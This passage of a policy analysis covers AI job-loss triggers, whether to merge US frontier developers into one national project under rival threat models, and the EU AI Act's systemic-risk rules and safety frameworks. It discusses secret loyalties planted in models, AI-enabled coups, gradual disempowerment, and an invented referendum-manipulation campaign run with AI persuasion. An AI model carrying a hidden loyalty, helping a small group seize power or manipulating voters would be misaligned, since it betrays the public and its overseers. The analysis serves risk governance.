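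A trigger that tracked the affected group would react sooner, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* already publishes updates that could serve as one. But suppose the law had released aid for AI-displaced workers once young people's employment in the jobs most exposed to AI, relative to the least exposed, fell ten points below its recent peak. That measure peaked in mid-2020 and had fallen about 13 points by November 2022, so the aid would have started before ChatGPT's release because a pandemic boom had ended.

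Measuring from the 2018–2019 level would have avoided that false alarm. The law would still have to specify the statistical method, because with a trigger of 15 points, the current estimate of 18 would release the aid, while the estimate of 9 that adjusts for education would not.

Wrongly blaming AI for job losses matters more for some policies than for others. Unemployed people need income whatever the reason they lost their jobs, so general support can start after even a small rise in job losses, without evidence of the cause. A tax on AI or a limit on its use would do nothing about jobs lost to remote work, so those measures need stronger evidence that AI caused the losses before they start.

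| Step | Assumption | Intervention | Indicator | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms adopt AI | Firms know when they adopted each tool | Reporting of AI use and of hires by age | Firms that use AI, Census Bureau survey | 22%, up from 18% eight months earlier (2026) |
| AI takes over tasks | Faster work becomes profit, and income shifts to capital | Taxes on AI profits | Extra coding activity and extra software releases after adoption | 180% and 30% (May 2026) |
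| Firms hire fewer people or dismiss more | Firms can tell which losses are due to AI | Reporting of AI-related dismissals and unfilled positions | Employment gap for exposed workers aged 22–25 | 19% (June 2026) |
| Incomes fall | There are jobs to move into | Retraining | Growth in young workers' employment in less exposed jobs since November 2022 | About 10% (June 2026) |
| Incomes fall | The loss is temporary | Wage insurance | Displaced workers' pay several years later | No data for AI |
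| Public finances and politics come under pressure | Unemployment rises fast enough to cross the line | Automatic payments | Unemployment rate, all workers and recent graduates aged 22–27 | 4.1% and 5.7% (June 2026) |

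## A single national AI project: one policy under rival threat models

Economists disagree about why junior hiring fell, but hardly anyone disputes that fewer jobs for beginners is a harm. Some AI policies, such as merging the leading American AI developers into a single government-led project, divide people more deeply because supporters and opponents fear different harms. Someone who fears a careless race with China may see the merger as a way to slow down safely, while someone who fears dictatorship may see it as a step towards one.

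### Splitting a threat model into claims

In its August 2026 essay *Causal Power*, the Compact Institute, a policy organisation, proposed a method for comparing such views. Most well-known accounts of AI's future are long essays that people read one at a time, so it is hard to find exactly where two of them disagree. The institute wants analysts to split each account into claims that people can dispute separately, word each claim so that evidence could settle it, and join the claims into chains. Analysts would then attach measurements to the claims and mark where an intervention would break the chain. *Crux discovery* is the search for the claim at which two accounts diverge.

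A claim is small enough when somebody can put a single probability on it without having to accept another claim first. The institute's example is the phrase "humans remain in the loop", which becomes five claims:

1. A person has a place in the chain of decision.
2. That person receives the information needed to judge the decision.
3. The person has time to act before the decision takes effect.
4. The person has the authority to refuse.
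5. A refusal changes what happens.

A law that requires an official to sign every decision by an AI system guarantees only the first claim. An official who gets 400 cases in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. If a file takes ten minutes to read, the third claim is false no matter how much authority the law grants.

To make the claim "AI can replace most human workers" checkable, the institute instead asks whether an AI system will, before 2030, complete unassisted over 80 per cent of a named set of tasks that each take human experts more than a week. This question will have a definite answer, but it differs from the original claim. A system could pass the test and replace few workers, just as a 180 per cent rise in coding activity led to only 30 per cent more software releases. Someone still has to justify using the question as a stand-in for the claim.

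The institute has published four example maps and appears to have added none since August. It is using Radiant, a tool from the forecasting platform Metaculus, to connect claims to forecasts. It plans to map four or five accounts in full, with feedback from the people who wrote them, and to run the simulations, but has done neither yet.

One of the four examples shows how hard it is to split claims. In it, *gradual disempowerment* and *AI as normal technology* differ on whether defensive AI becomes stronger than offensive AI over time. But the accompanying explanation is about adoption, which lags behind invention in one account and is sped up by competition in the other. Defenders could gain the advantage whether adoption is fast or slow, so under the institute's rule these are two claims.

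### What the merger would involve

People with little else in common support more state control of AI. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, June 2026) reports that President Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders were both open to partial public ownership of AI companies. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (November 2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman calls for confiscating the companies outright and describes AI as a deeply dangerous enterprise that is embedding itself in the security state. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes such control, arguing that every major technological revolution brings calls for central management in the name of safety, security or jobs.

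Public ownership and a merger are different policies. A government could own a tenth of each of five competing companies, or it could merge the five into one privately owned company. The comparison below uses a strong version of the merger, in which the US government combines the leading developers' staff, chips and models, directs the resulting project, and forbids anyone else in the country to train frontier models.

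*Causal Power* points out that such a "hard nationalization" assumes that frontier capabilities and infrastructure are concentrated enough for a government to take control of them. If developers abroad publish open-weight models of similar strength, the government will have taken over several companies without gaining control of the technology. The concentration assumption matters under all the threat models below.

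The most detailed comparison of one project with several is *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Forethought presents the comparison as a rough research note. Its firmest conclusion is that nobody should be very confident that centralising would be good, and its tentative best guess is that centralising would probably do more harm than good.

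### If the danger is a race

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's lead is small partly because Chinese spies have stolen one of its models. In the scenario's happier ending, the US government shuts down the trailing American companies' projects and gives OpenBrain most of their computing power. This lets OpenBrain slow down without losing its lead.

Whether this works depends partly on how China responds. In the invented figures below, the milestone could be any dangerous level of ability.

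| Situation | US project reaches the milestone | Chinese project reaches it | US lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No merger | 12 months | 14 months | 2 months |
| Merger, no Chinese response | 9 months | 14 months | 5 months |
| Merger, China merges its developers too | 9 months | 11 months | 2 months |
| Same, and bureaucracy costs the US project two months | 11 months | 11 months | None |

In the second row, the United States could spend three extra months on safety and still be as far ahead as before. In the third, both countries reach the milestone three months sooner, with no extra time to check anything. Forethought thinks all of these effects are possible and can't say which would be strongest. It adds that a government that had merged its companies to beat China might find it politically harder to pause, even with a bigger lead.

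The effect on theft is also uncertain. A single project would have fewer security systems to defend and could get the government's best protection. But it would be a more attractive target, and spies might attack it earlier and harder. If it grew larger than all the separate projects combined, it would also have more staff and buildings to protect. Forethought therefore thinks a merger is more likely to stop weaker thieves than China, which has the most resources and the strongest motive.

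Another argument for merging is that each additional developer adds another chance that someone will build a dangerous system. If five projects each have an independent 10 per cent chance of building one, the chance that at least one does so is 41 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a single project. The chances are probably not independent, though, because developers use similar methods and tend to make the same mistakes. If either all five or none of them would build a dangerous system, merging them would not reduce the risk. Competition can also improve safety, since rivals have a reason to look for faults in each other's models and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible.

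The biggest doubt is whether the project would use its lead for safety. In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, the people overseeing OpenBrain know about the danger and carry on anyway, with disastrous results. Comparing the endings suggests that a merger can give those people more time without ensuring that they use it for safety, though this argument isn't in the scenario itself.

### If the danger is a coup

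*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), another Forethought report, observes that anyone who seizes power today needs the cooperation of many soldiers and officials. If AI systems could do their work, a few leaders might no longer need that cooperation. The report names three sources of danger. Developers might build AI systems that are loyal to a head of state or a chief executive instead of to the law. Someone might plant a *secret loyalty*, which makes a system serve one person while appearing to serve everybody. Or a small group might have exclusive access to the strongest systems.

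A merger makes exclusive access more likely because a single project can keep its best model to itself, while companies that compete for customers have to sell theirs or fall behind. A single project would also work more closely with the government than several companies could because, as Forethought notes, the one president has limited time. That would give the project the state's powers and deprive the state of an independent source of expertise.

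A single project would make secret loyalties harder to find because fewer outsiders would have the skill and the motive to look. Suppose each independent team that examines a model has a 30 per cent chance of finding a hidden loyalty. Four teams would then have a 76 per cent chance of finding it between them. The chance depends on how many independent teams have access, and a single project could still invite four from outside. This suggests that a well-designed merger could avoid part of the danger.

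Forethought discusses designs in which the government lets many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, and bars the project from political lobbying or investing in the media. But without the competition for customers that forces companies to share their technology, the project would stop sharing if someone changed the rule requiring it. Forethought had seen no plan that explained what would make the project obey its rules once it had become very powerful.

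The strength of this objection depends on whether people inside the government would resist. *Liberty by Design* argues that institutions often avoid illegal acts because employees might refuse or inform the public, and that most soldiers would not fire on civilians even under orders. A fully automated institution loses both restraints. Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote the coups report, thinks power could become extremely concentrated even without a coup. In an interview that Qureshi introduces, she says that checks and balances developed over centuries to work at human speed and may not carry over to large AI workforces.

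Ackerman also wants to keep a few people from controlling AI, but reaches the opposite recommendation. In his threat model, the danger comes from the companies' owners, so transferring control to the state removes it. The coups report includes heads of state among the people who might seize power, so the same transfer could create the danger. The choice between the two recommendations depends on whether voters, courts and legislatures could restrain a government with the strongest AI better than laws and competitors can restrain the companies.

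A related conflict already affects smaller policies. *The coup that arrived early* argues that the coups report's warning came true when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview along with Project Glasswing, which limited who could use the model. This is an overstatement, because restricting a model to vetted organisations falls far short of using it to seize power. But the essay is right that such limits create exclusive access, so keeping a hacking tool from ransomware groups also gives the few who have it an advantage over everyone else.

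### If the danger is gradual

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence without a coup or an AI rebellion. Economies and states serve people partly because they depend on human workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to people's wishes. Companies and countries that keep relying on people fall behind those that don't, so the process can continue even if nobody wants the result.

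The paper's argument doesn't depend on the number of developers, so we have to infer what a merger would do. It would end competition between developers, but the firms and agencies that use AI would still compete with one another and have the same reasons to replace people.

A state-owned project could also make the problem worse by giving the government an income that doesn't depend on its citizens' work. Suppose taxes on people's wages and spending supply $80 of every $100 a government collects. If a quarter of those people stopped working in protest, the government would lose 20 per cent of its revenue. If the AI project later supplied $80 of every $100 and people only $20, the same protest would cost the government 5 per cent. People could still vote, but they would have lost most of their economic leverage.

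One possible benefit of the merger is that a government that controlled the only frontier project could refuse to supply AI for certain roles, such as judging court cases or commanding police. No single company can keep AI out of these roles while its rivals are willing to sell it. The effect depends on whether the government would use its control to protect people's roles or to raise money and cut costs. Competition with other countries would push it towards cutting costs.

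### If AI is a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) rejects the assumption, shared by the race and coup accounts, that whoever builds the most capable AI quickly gains enormous power. It compares AI to electricity and the internet. The technology may improve rapidly, but organisations take decades to change how they work, which limits how fast AI affects the world. Governments would therefore have time for ordinary regulation, and would have no sudden advantage to seize or defend.

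Narayanan and Kapoor recommend *resilience*, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from many kinds of harm. They oppose policies that keep AI in a few hands, because these concentrate power, reduce competition and create single points of failure. A national project would be an extreme case, although applying their argument to a merger requires a small inference. If every hospital, bank and agency used versions of one model, a flaw in it could affect them all at once.

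Evidence from 2026 supports part of this account and challenges the rest. Only 22 per cent of US firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI, which fits slow adoption. But about 700 AI agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and the damage they did didn't depend on organisations changing how they work. Slow adoption limits harms from everyday business use of AI, but it gives less protection against a system that can act on its own or a government that decides to automate its police.

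### Where the policy helps and harms

| Threat model | Effect of the merger | Deciding assumption | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race with theft | Helps if the lead grows and the project spends it on safety; otherwise nothing or harm | China does not match the merger, and the project's leaders are willing to slow down | Effects on racing and theft from Forethought; willingness to slow down inferred |
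| AI-enabled coups | Harms | Rules for the project would not hold once it was powerful | Forethought |
| Gradual disempowerment | Mostly nothing; could harm or help | How the government uses its control over the supply of AI | Inferred |
| AI as normal technology | Harms, with little benefit | Adoption is slow enough for ordinary rules to work | Case against concentration from Narayanan and Kapoor; application to a merger inferred |

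The threat models aren't equally likely or equally serious, so counting the rows would be a poor way to decide. As an invented example, suppose the chance of a catastrophe caused by racing is 10 per cent, and a merger would cut it by a fifth, or two percentage points, but double the chance of a coup. The merger would remove more risk than it adds if the chance of a coup is 1 per cent to begin with, but not if it is 3 per cent. Two people could therefore agree on every effect in the table and still disagree about the policy, because they differ on how likely a coup was in the first place. Forethought finds the relative size of the risks as unclear as the effects of merging.

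This shows a limit of crux discovery. The race and normal-technology accounts disagree about how quickly capability becomes power, so evidence on that question could weaken one of them. But the race and coup accounts can both be true, so no single claim would decide between them. A map would show the same merger reducing risk through one chain and increasing it through another. To decide on the merger, a government would have to estimate both effects.

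*Causal Power* admits two other weaknesses. A tidy set of chains can suggest more certainty than the evidence supports, because some causal links will be missing and analysts will draw others at the wrong level of detail. Analysts also have to decide how finely to split each claim. "China speeds up" could become separate claims about what Chinese leaders learn, how they interpret it and how many chips they can get, and each of those could be split again. The institute replies that its maps are working models, open to challenge, and that it will build them in public with forecasters and the people behind each account. That answer is reasonable only if those people take part, so the missing feedback from them matters.

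The table has the same weakness. For instance, it leaves out a threat model in which investors lose confidence and the government takes over failing AI companies to rescue them. Nobody would have chosen the resulting merger for safety, and it would probably lack the rules that a planned project would have.

Changing the policy may be easier than settling which threat model is right. Forethought prefers measures that would help whether there is one project or several. Similarly, RAND recommends keeping options open, as Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 473*. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* also argues that, if the first AGI project might grow into something like a world government, a coalition of democracies should run it under a temporary agreement with fixed voting shares. This would make it harder for one president to take control, but wouldn't stop China from speeding up in response.

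### What the United States has done

In late 2026, the US government was coordinating AI policy more centrally without merging any developers. In October, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. According to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, the force answers to the president and his chief of staff, and has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the federal government's role. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* adds that the force will not operate as a research laboratory. The force's report, due around the start of February 2027 if the 120 days began with the announcement, could recommend a larger role for the state.

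The Genesis Mission, which officials compare to the Manhattan Project, is even less like a merger. It began in November 2025 and connects AI and supercomputers with national laboratories to speed up science. Huxiu's *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, reports that the Department of Energy chose 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications in July 2026. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87 and companies 19. The programme spreads money among hundreds of teams that use AI, whereas a merger would put the teams that build frontier AI under one command. Comparing both to the Manhattan Project hides this difference. Gibbons's *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026) argues more generally that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

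Congress may become a stronger check on a national project. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won majorities in both houses in November and plan to investigate AI companies, chip exports and the government's use of AI for surveillance. The FRONTIER Act, a bill under revision, would add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. An opposition majority makes it more likely that rules on a national project would be enforced, but only until the next election, and a merger would be much harder to reverse.

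### Indicators for the deciding assumptions

*The number of developers near the frontier* affects whether a merger is feasible and how much competition it would remove. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites a count of 29 new AI laboratories founded over two years that together raised $23 billion. Fewer than 35 per cent had released a commercial product, so the number of laboratories is a poor measure of how many could replace a leading developer. A better indicator would be the number of developers whose best model is within, say, six months of the leader's.

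*How often the lead changes* is an ambiguous indicator. If the lead passes between three companies several times a year, someone worried about a race sees a reason to merge them because the pressure to cut corners is heavy, while someone worried about a coup sees a reason to keep them separate because no company keeps exclusive access for long. Each side should therefore say in advance what it would conclude from a given reading. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led the Artificial Analysis index in late September 2026, but one reading can't show how often the lead changes. Public rankings also omit unreleased models, such as OpenAI's shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, so a developer could hold a large private lead.

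*Who can command the model* depends on access as well as ownership. An auditor could list everyone who can change a model's instructions, use it without the usual limits or switch off its monitoring, and check whether any one person can do so alone. Early in 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic had a public dispute that Curl and Rozenshtein call a flashpoint over surveillance with AI. A separate company can at least contest what a government wants to do with its model, and a merger would remove that ability.

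Private ownership doesn't guarantee independence from the government, though. Lau and colleagues recount that Nvidia's chief executive resigned in November and returned 11 days later, after Trump lobbied the board directly. The government neither owned the company nor made the decision, but the president's wishes clearly mattered. An indicator that recorded only formal ownership would miss this influence.

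The five claims about humans in the loop are useful for testing *whether officials can refuse*. Inspectors could slip unlawful orders into exercises and count how many a person stops before they take effect. If an order goes through, inspectors would check which claim had failed. The official may not have understood the order, may have had too little time, or may have refused and been overruled. The same test could measure how often the AI model refuses, which matters more as fewer people stand between an order and its execution.

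| Step | Assumption | Intervention | Indicator | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers race and neglect safety | China does not match the merger, and the project spends its lead on safety | Merger into one project | Changes of lead, and months between first and second | Claude Opus 5.5 led one index (September 2026); no series |
| Spies steal a model | Better protection outweighs stronger attacks | Government security for one project | Staged thefts that succeed | No data |
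| A few people gain exclusive access | Rules for the project hold once it is powerful | Outside audits and companies that sell the project's models | Developers within six months of the leader; people who can command the model alone | 29 new laboratories in two years, few with products; no data on command |
| The state stops depending on people | The government uses its control to protect people's roles | Limits on AI in courts, police and the army | Unlawful orders in exercises that officials stop | No data |
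| One flaw spreads everywhere | Adoption is slow enough for ordinary rules to work | Several competing developers instead of a merger | Firms that use AI, Census Bureau survey | 22% (2026) |

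## The European Union's rules for the most capable models

One part of the European Union's AI Act applies only to companies that develop the most capable models. Like a threat-model map, it specifies which models are a source of risk, which harms their developers must consider, what they must measure, and what they must do if the results are bad. Developers have had to comply since August 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce the rules a year later.

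### Which models the law covers

The Act's name for these models is *general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*. A risk is systemic if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely through products built on a model. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 51*, an online copy of the classification rules, a model falls into this category if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the Commission designates it as equivalent.

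Capabilities are hard to measure, so the law also sets a threshold based on training computation. According to the text published by ai-act-law.eu, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are simple calculations such as multiplying two numbers. A company would need to run about 3,200 chips for three months to reach the threshold if each chip did 400 trillion useful operations a second.

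The presumption is reliable only to the extent that training compute tracks dangerous ability. In a well-known counterexample, the research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than to train GPT-4.5, which came out a few months earlier and was less capable. Both models probably passed 10²⁵ FLOP, so the presumption covered both. The case shows that ranking models by compute can misorder their capabilities, but it does not show that a dangerous model escaped the rules.

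Better algorithms are a bigger problem for a fixed compute threshold. The table shows how much compute a developer would need to match a model that took exactly 10²⁵ FLOP to train in 2023. It uses the two estimates of yearly efficiency gains from Cunningham and colleagues' work on self-sustaining acceleration.

| Year | Efficiency triples each year | Efficiency grows tenfold each year |
|---|---|---|
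| 2023 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| 2025 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 10²³ |
| 2026 | 3.7 × 10²³ | 10²² |

On the lower estimate, a developer in 2026 needs 1/27 of the original compute, and the presumption no longer applies to the resulting model. On the higher estimate, the compute falls below even 10²³ FLOP. CSET (2025) explains that the EU starts to treat a model as general-purpose at that level and imposes duties on transparency and copyright.

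The models just above the threshold keep getting stronger. If training efficiency triples each year, a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026 will be as capable as one trained with 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2023. Chips also improve, so more companies can afford a training run of that size. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the coming months. In a statement published with the code's text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's safety code cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass it within a few years.

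Whether the threshold should go up or down depends on what makes a model dangerous. If the danger starts at a fixed level of ability, such as giving real help with a biological weapon, the threshold should fall each year as that level takes less compute to reach. If only the leading models are dangerous, perhaps because defenders have adapted to the older ones, it should rise with the frontier. The Act's definition of systemic risk follows the second view, and the chairs drafted the code on the assumption that these rules would apply to only five to 15 companies. France and Germany also want a higher threshold, but their aim is to ease the burden on local firms, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025).

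The second view can hide growth in total risk because it compares each model only with earlier ones, a weakness that Jackson and colleagues also found in companies' cyber thresholds. The chairs' code has one rule of this kind, which exempts a developer from protecting a model against theft if a more capable model is free to download. That rule is sensible because a thief could download the better model instead, but it doesn't mean the downloadable model is harmless.

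The Act obliges the Commission to amend the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make it outdated. An internal note summarised in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review among the year's priorities, but in April the Commission still had not committed to a change.

The threshold also does not count the compute used to run a model after training. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of completing a hacking task in one attempt. If it makes 20 independent attempts and can check whether each one worked, its chance of success rises to 88 per cent with no extra training. The code partly corrects for this by requiring developers to update their risk assessment if extra compute during use materially changes what a model can do, but this requirement applies only to models already in the category.

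### The case for compute as a first filter

Supporters of the threshold can accept all of this and still defend it, because the law uses compute to decide which models deserve a closer look, not to measure danger. Developers know roughly how much compute a training run will take before it begins, whereas tests of ability need a model to test. That makes early warning possible, and developers have to notify the Commission when they know they are developing a model in this category. A regulator can also check the compute figure against records of chips and cloud bills, so it is less open to dispute than a benchmark score.

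To judge such a filter, suppose there are 300 models, ten of them dangerous, and a full evaluation of each takes one team a month. A threshold that selects 40 models, nine of them dangerous, cuts the work from 300 team-months to 40 and misses one dangerous model. A higher threshold that selects 15 models, seven of them dangerous, saves another 25 team-months but misses two more. The first threshold is better if an undetected dangerous model would do more harm than a year of extra testing. This favours a fairly low threshold combined with a quick exit for harmless models. The chairs asked for such an exit, a fast and reliable way for developers to contest the presumption.

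Because the threshold can miss models that should be covered, the Commission can also designate a model below it, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. The panel had only just held its first meeting when enforcement began, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

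Someone has to notice the model first, and in July 2025 the chairs complained that nobody was responsible for this. They recommended a foresight unit to follow frontier developments, and 100 staff for the Commission's AI safety unit. A later report by Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, still found the projected staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. In its internal note, the Commission also postponed work on the criteria for systemic risk, which would matter most for models that compute doesn't identify. The defence of compute as a first filter is sound in principle, but the EU has put much less work into the second stage.

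### What the Code of Practice asks developers to do

The Act requires developers to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks without explaining how. The *Code of Practice*, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, provides the details. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes it as a voluntary tool. Regulators presume that developers who sign and follow the Code comply with the Act, while those who don't sign must show their compliance in some other way. Meta declined to sign, while OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral supported the Code.

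The chapter on safety and security sets out a sequence that developers have to complete before releasing a model:

1. *Identify the risks.* A developer looks for risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.
2. *Write scenarios* in which each risk leads to harm.
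3. *Gather evidence*, both from tests of the model and from outside sources such as incident records, expert interviews and forecasts.
4. *Model and estimate the risk.* The developer traces the pathways to harm and estimates how likely and how severe it would be.
5. *Compare the result with acceptance criteria* that the developer has set in advance. For the four compulsory risks, these must include measurable tiers of capability, at least one of which the model has not reached.
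6. *Decide.* The developer may proceed only if each risk and the overall risk are acceptable. Otherwise it has to add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and hold back or withdraw the model if necessary.

Developers must also forecast when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, but they must state their assumptions.

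This is close to the method for drawing causal chains, with the tiers as trigger values. The Code also has an equivalent of signposts. By the time a developer releases a model, it must send the Commission's AI Office a report that justifies the release and states the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. If one of those conditions occurs, the developer must revise the report. For example, a company that argues its model is safe because it refuses dangerous requests might list as a condition that outside testers get past the refusals in less than ten hours of work. Readers of the report would then know to watch how long testers take.

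The Code is less strict about the form of risk estimates. A developer can express a risk as a probability distribution or simply as "moderate", so two companies could use the same word for risks that differ a hundredfold.

### Following one risk: harmful manipulation

The Code defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, aimed at large populations or important decision-makers. A developer working through the steps could start with an invented scenario in which a foreign government wants to change the result of a close referendum. Its contractors get a model to cooperate, set up fake accounts that social networks fail to remove, and start conversations with undecided voters. Some of those voters change their minds and still hold the new opinion on polling day.

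The best recent evidence concerns the conversation itself. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026), a preprint from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The donations are stronger evidence than a survey of opinions because people had to act on what they heard. But the ratio doesn't show how many people changed their behaviour, and persuading someone to give a little money is different from persuading them to change their vote.

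The next step is to model the rest of the chain. Suppose two million people vote and the leading side is ahead by 20,000 votes. Each voter who switches away from the leading side cuts the lead by two, so the contractors need slightly more than 10,000 switches. They contact 500,000 people, and 20,000 of them reply and keep talking. Half of those who change their minds change back before polling day.

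| Situation | Conversations | Voters persuaded | Still persuaded on polling day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion at the level of a good canvasser | 20,000 | 5% | 500 |
| Three times as persuasive | 20,000 | 15% | 1,500 |
| Three times as persuasive, seven times as many conversations | 140,000 | 15% | 10,500 |

Tripling the persuasive power leaves the campaign far short unless it also reaches many more people. A laboratory study provides little evidence about reach because its participants have already agreed to take part. Voters can ignore a stranger's message, and the other side may be running its own campaign. AI makes conversations cheaper. At 30 a day, human canvassers would need more than 4,600 working days to hold 140,000 conversations. But low cost doesn't make anyone reply, so the number of voters who hold long conversations with false accounts would be a better indicator for this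 scenario than persuasion scores.

Two other routes avoid the problem of reach. The first is through a chatbot that already reaches hundreds of millions of users, where whoever controls its instructions could tilt its answers without opening false accounts. The Code treats the number of users as a source of risk, and developers have to give the AI Office the model's standing instructions and the principles it should follow. The second is to influence one important official over months of ordinary use. A persuasion study is much more informative about these two routes than about those limited by reach, because the main obstacle in both is persuading people in conversation.

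The developer then compares its findings with its tiers. It might, for example, have set three:

- The model matches ordinary campaign workers in a controlled trial.
- The model outperforms experts in a controlled trial.
- In a field trial, the model changes opinions for at least a month.

A model that did as well as the best systems in the June study would be in the second tier, so the developer would need the safeguards it had planned for that tier and a forecast for the third. The developer would also need a safety margin, because tests can miss part of what a model can do. If a tier begins at twice a canvasser's effect and tests may understate the effect by a quarter, the developer should act when the measured effect reaches one and a half times a canvasser's.

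Requiring a forecast is one of the Code's better ideas, since even specialists were wrong by years about when AI would match a top team of virologists. If the AI Office keeps each company's forecasts and compares them with what actually happens, it can identify companies that are regularly surprised by their own models and therefore need wider safety margins.

The Act also has a measure aimed at voters. Since August 2026, companies have had to tell people when they are talking to AI and to label deepfakes. This works only if the people running the system obey the law and voters become more cautious once they know. The first condition fails in the referendum scenario, because the contractors would be very unlikely to label their own false accounts. The rule is more useful against a legitimate company that wants its sales chatbot to pass for a person.

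### What company frameworks promise

The Code requires each signatory to have a *safety framework*, a policy that explains how the company identifies, measures and reduces severe risks. Twelve companies had already published one after a 2024 summit in Seoul. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all 12 frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 per cent (Cohere) to 34 per cent (Anthropic), with a median of 18 per cent.

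A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent, which means much of the shortfall doesn't depend on unsolved research problems. The gap between the best practices and the median company is widest in governance, where the best practices add up to 75 per cent and the median is 20 per cent. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. For analysing and evaluating risk, the best practices add up to only 39 per cent, which suggests companies have few good examples to copy in this area. Most companies scored close to zero on looking for risks that nobody has yet listed.

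SaferAI carried out the assessment, and the criteria follow a scheme that its own researchers helped to write, so a company could score badly because it disagrees with SaferAI about how to manage risk. The scores are also based on what companies have written down, which may be better or worse than what they do. Anthropic's score of 34 per cent applies to an earlier version of its framework. The company rewrote the framework in February 2026 and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

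The most important finding for threat models is that every company scored below 25 per cent on defining its *risk tolerance*, the greatest probability and severity of harm that it will accept. Most frameworks contain capability thresholds instead. The two differ because the same capability can carry very different risks. A model that could help with cyberattacks is less dangerous if only 200 vetted researchers can use it than if anyone can download it.

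Stelling and colleagues want companies to connect capability to risk with pairs of thresholds. When a measure of danger reaches a certain level, a measure of the safeguards must reach a matching one. Suppose a company's tolerance is a 0.1 per cent chance per year of contributing to a major attack, and a new model without safeguards would create a 1 per cent chance. The safeguards must then remove 90 per cent of that risk. If the next model would create a 4 per cent chance, they must remove 97.5 per cent. If the company has never stated its tolerance, nobody can work out whether the "stronger safeguards" it promises for the second model are strong enough.

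The Code doesn't fully close this gap. Developers must refer to capabilities in their tiers and explain how the tiers keep risk acceptable, but risk estimates are optional. Companies also choose how much risk to accept. CSET argues that setting the criteria beforehand at least stops a company from relaxing them when it wants to release a model, which is slightly too strong because companies can update their frameworks. They have to record what they changed and why, and send the new version to the AI Office within five working days, so a change made to allow a release would be hard to hide from the regulator. It would be easier to hide from the public, because companies publish only summaries, and only when these are necessary for dealing with systemic risk.

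### Why if-then commitments are still useful

An *if-then commitment* is a promise to take a stated action if a model reaches a stated capability. Such promises have advantages even when they aren't based on a risk tolerance. A developer can measure many capabilities before release, while estimates of risk can be as uncertain as those for ransomware. A rule that depended on such an estimate would lead to arguments about whether a model had crossed the threshold.

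People who disagree about the future can also accept the same commitment. Someone who thinks AI will never be able to run a cyberattack alone gives up very little by promising safeguards for a model that can. A company that makes the promise early does so before it has a finished product and a release date to protect. It also has time to build the safeguards before a test shows they are needed.

These advantages disappear if the "then" part of a commitment is vague. Most of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues read use phrases such as "may consider" for serious actions like pausing development, and many promise to develop safeguards later without naming them. Several also measure risk relative to competitors, so one company's lower standard can give the rest a reason to lower theirs. A good commitment specifies the test, the result that triggers action, the action and the person who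 can order it. The Code requires some of this, including measurable tiers and a high-level description of the safeguards for each.

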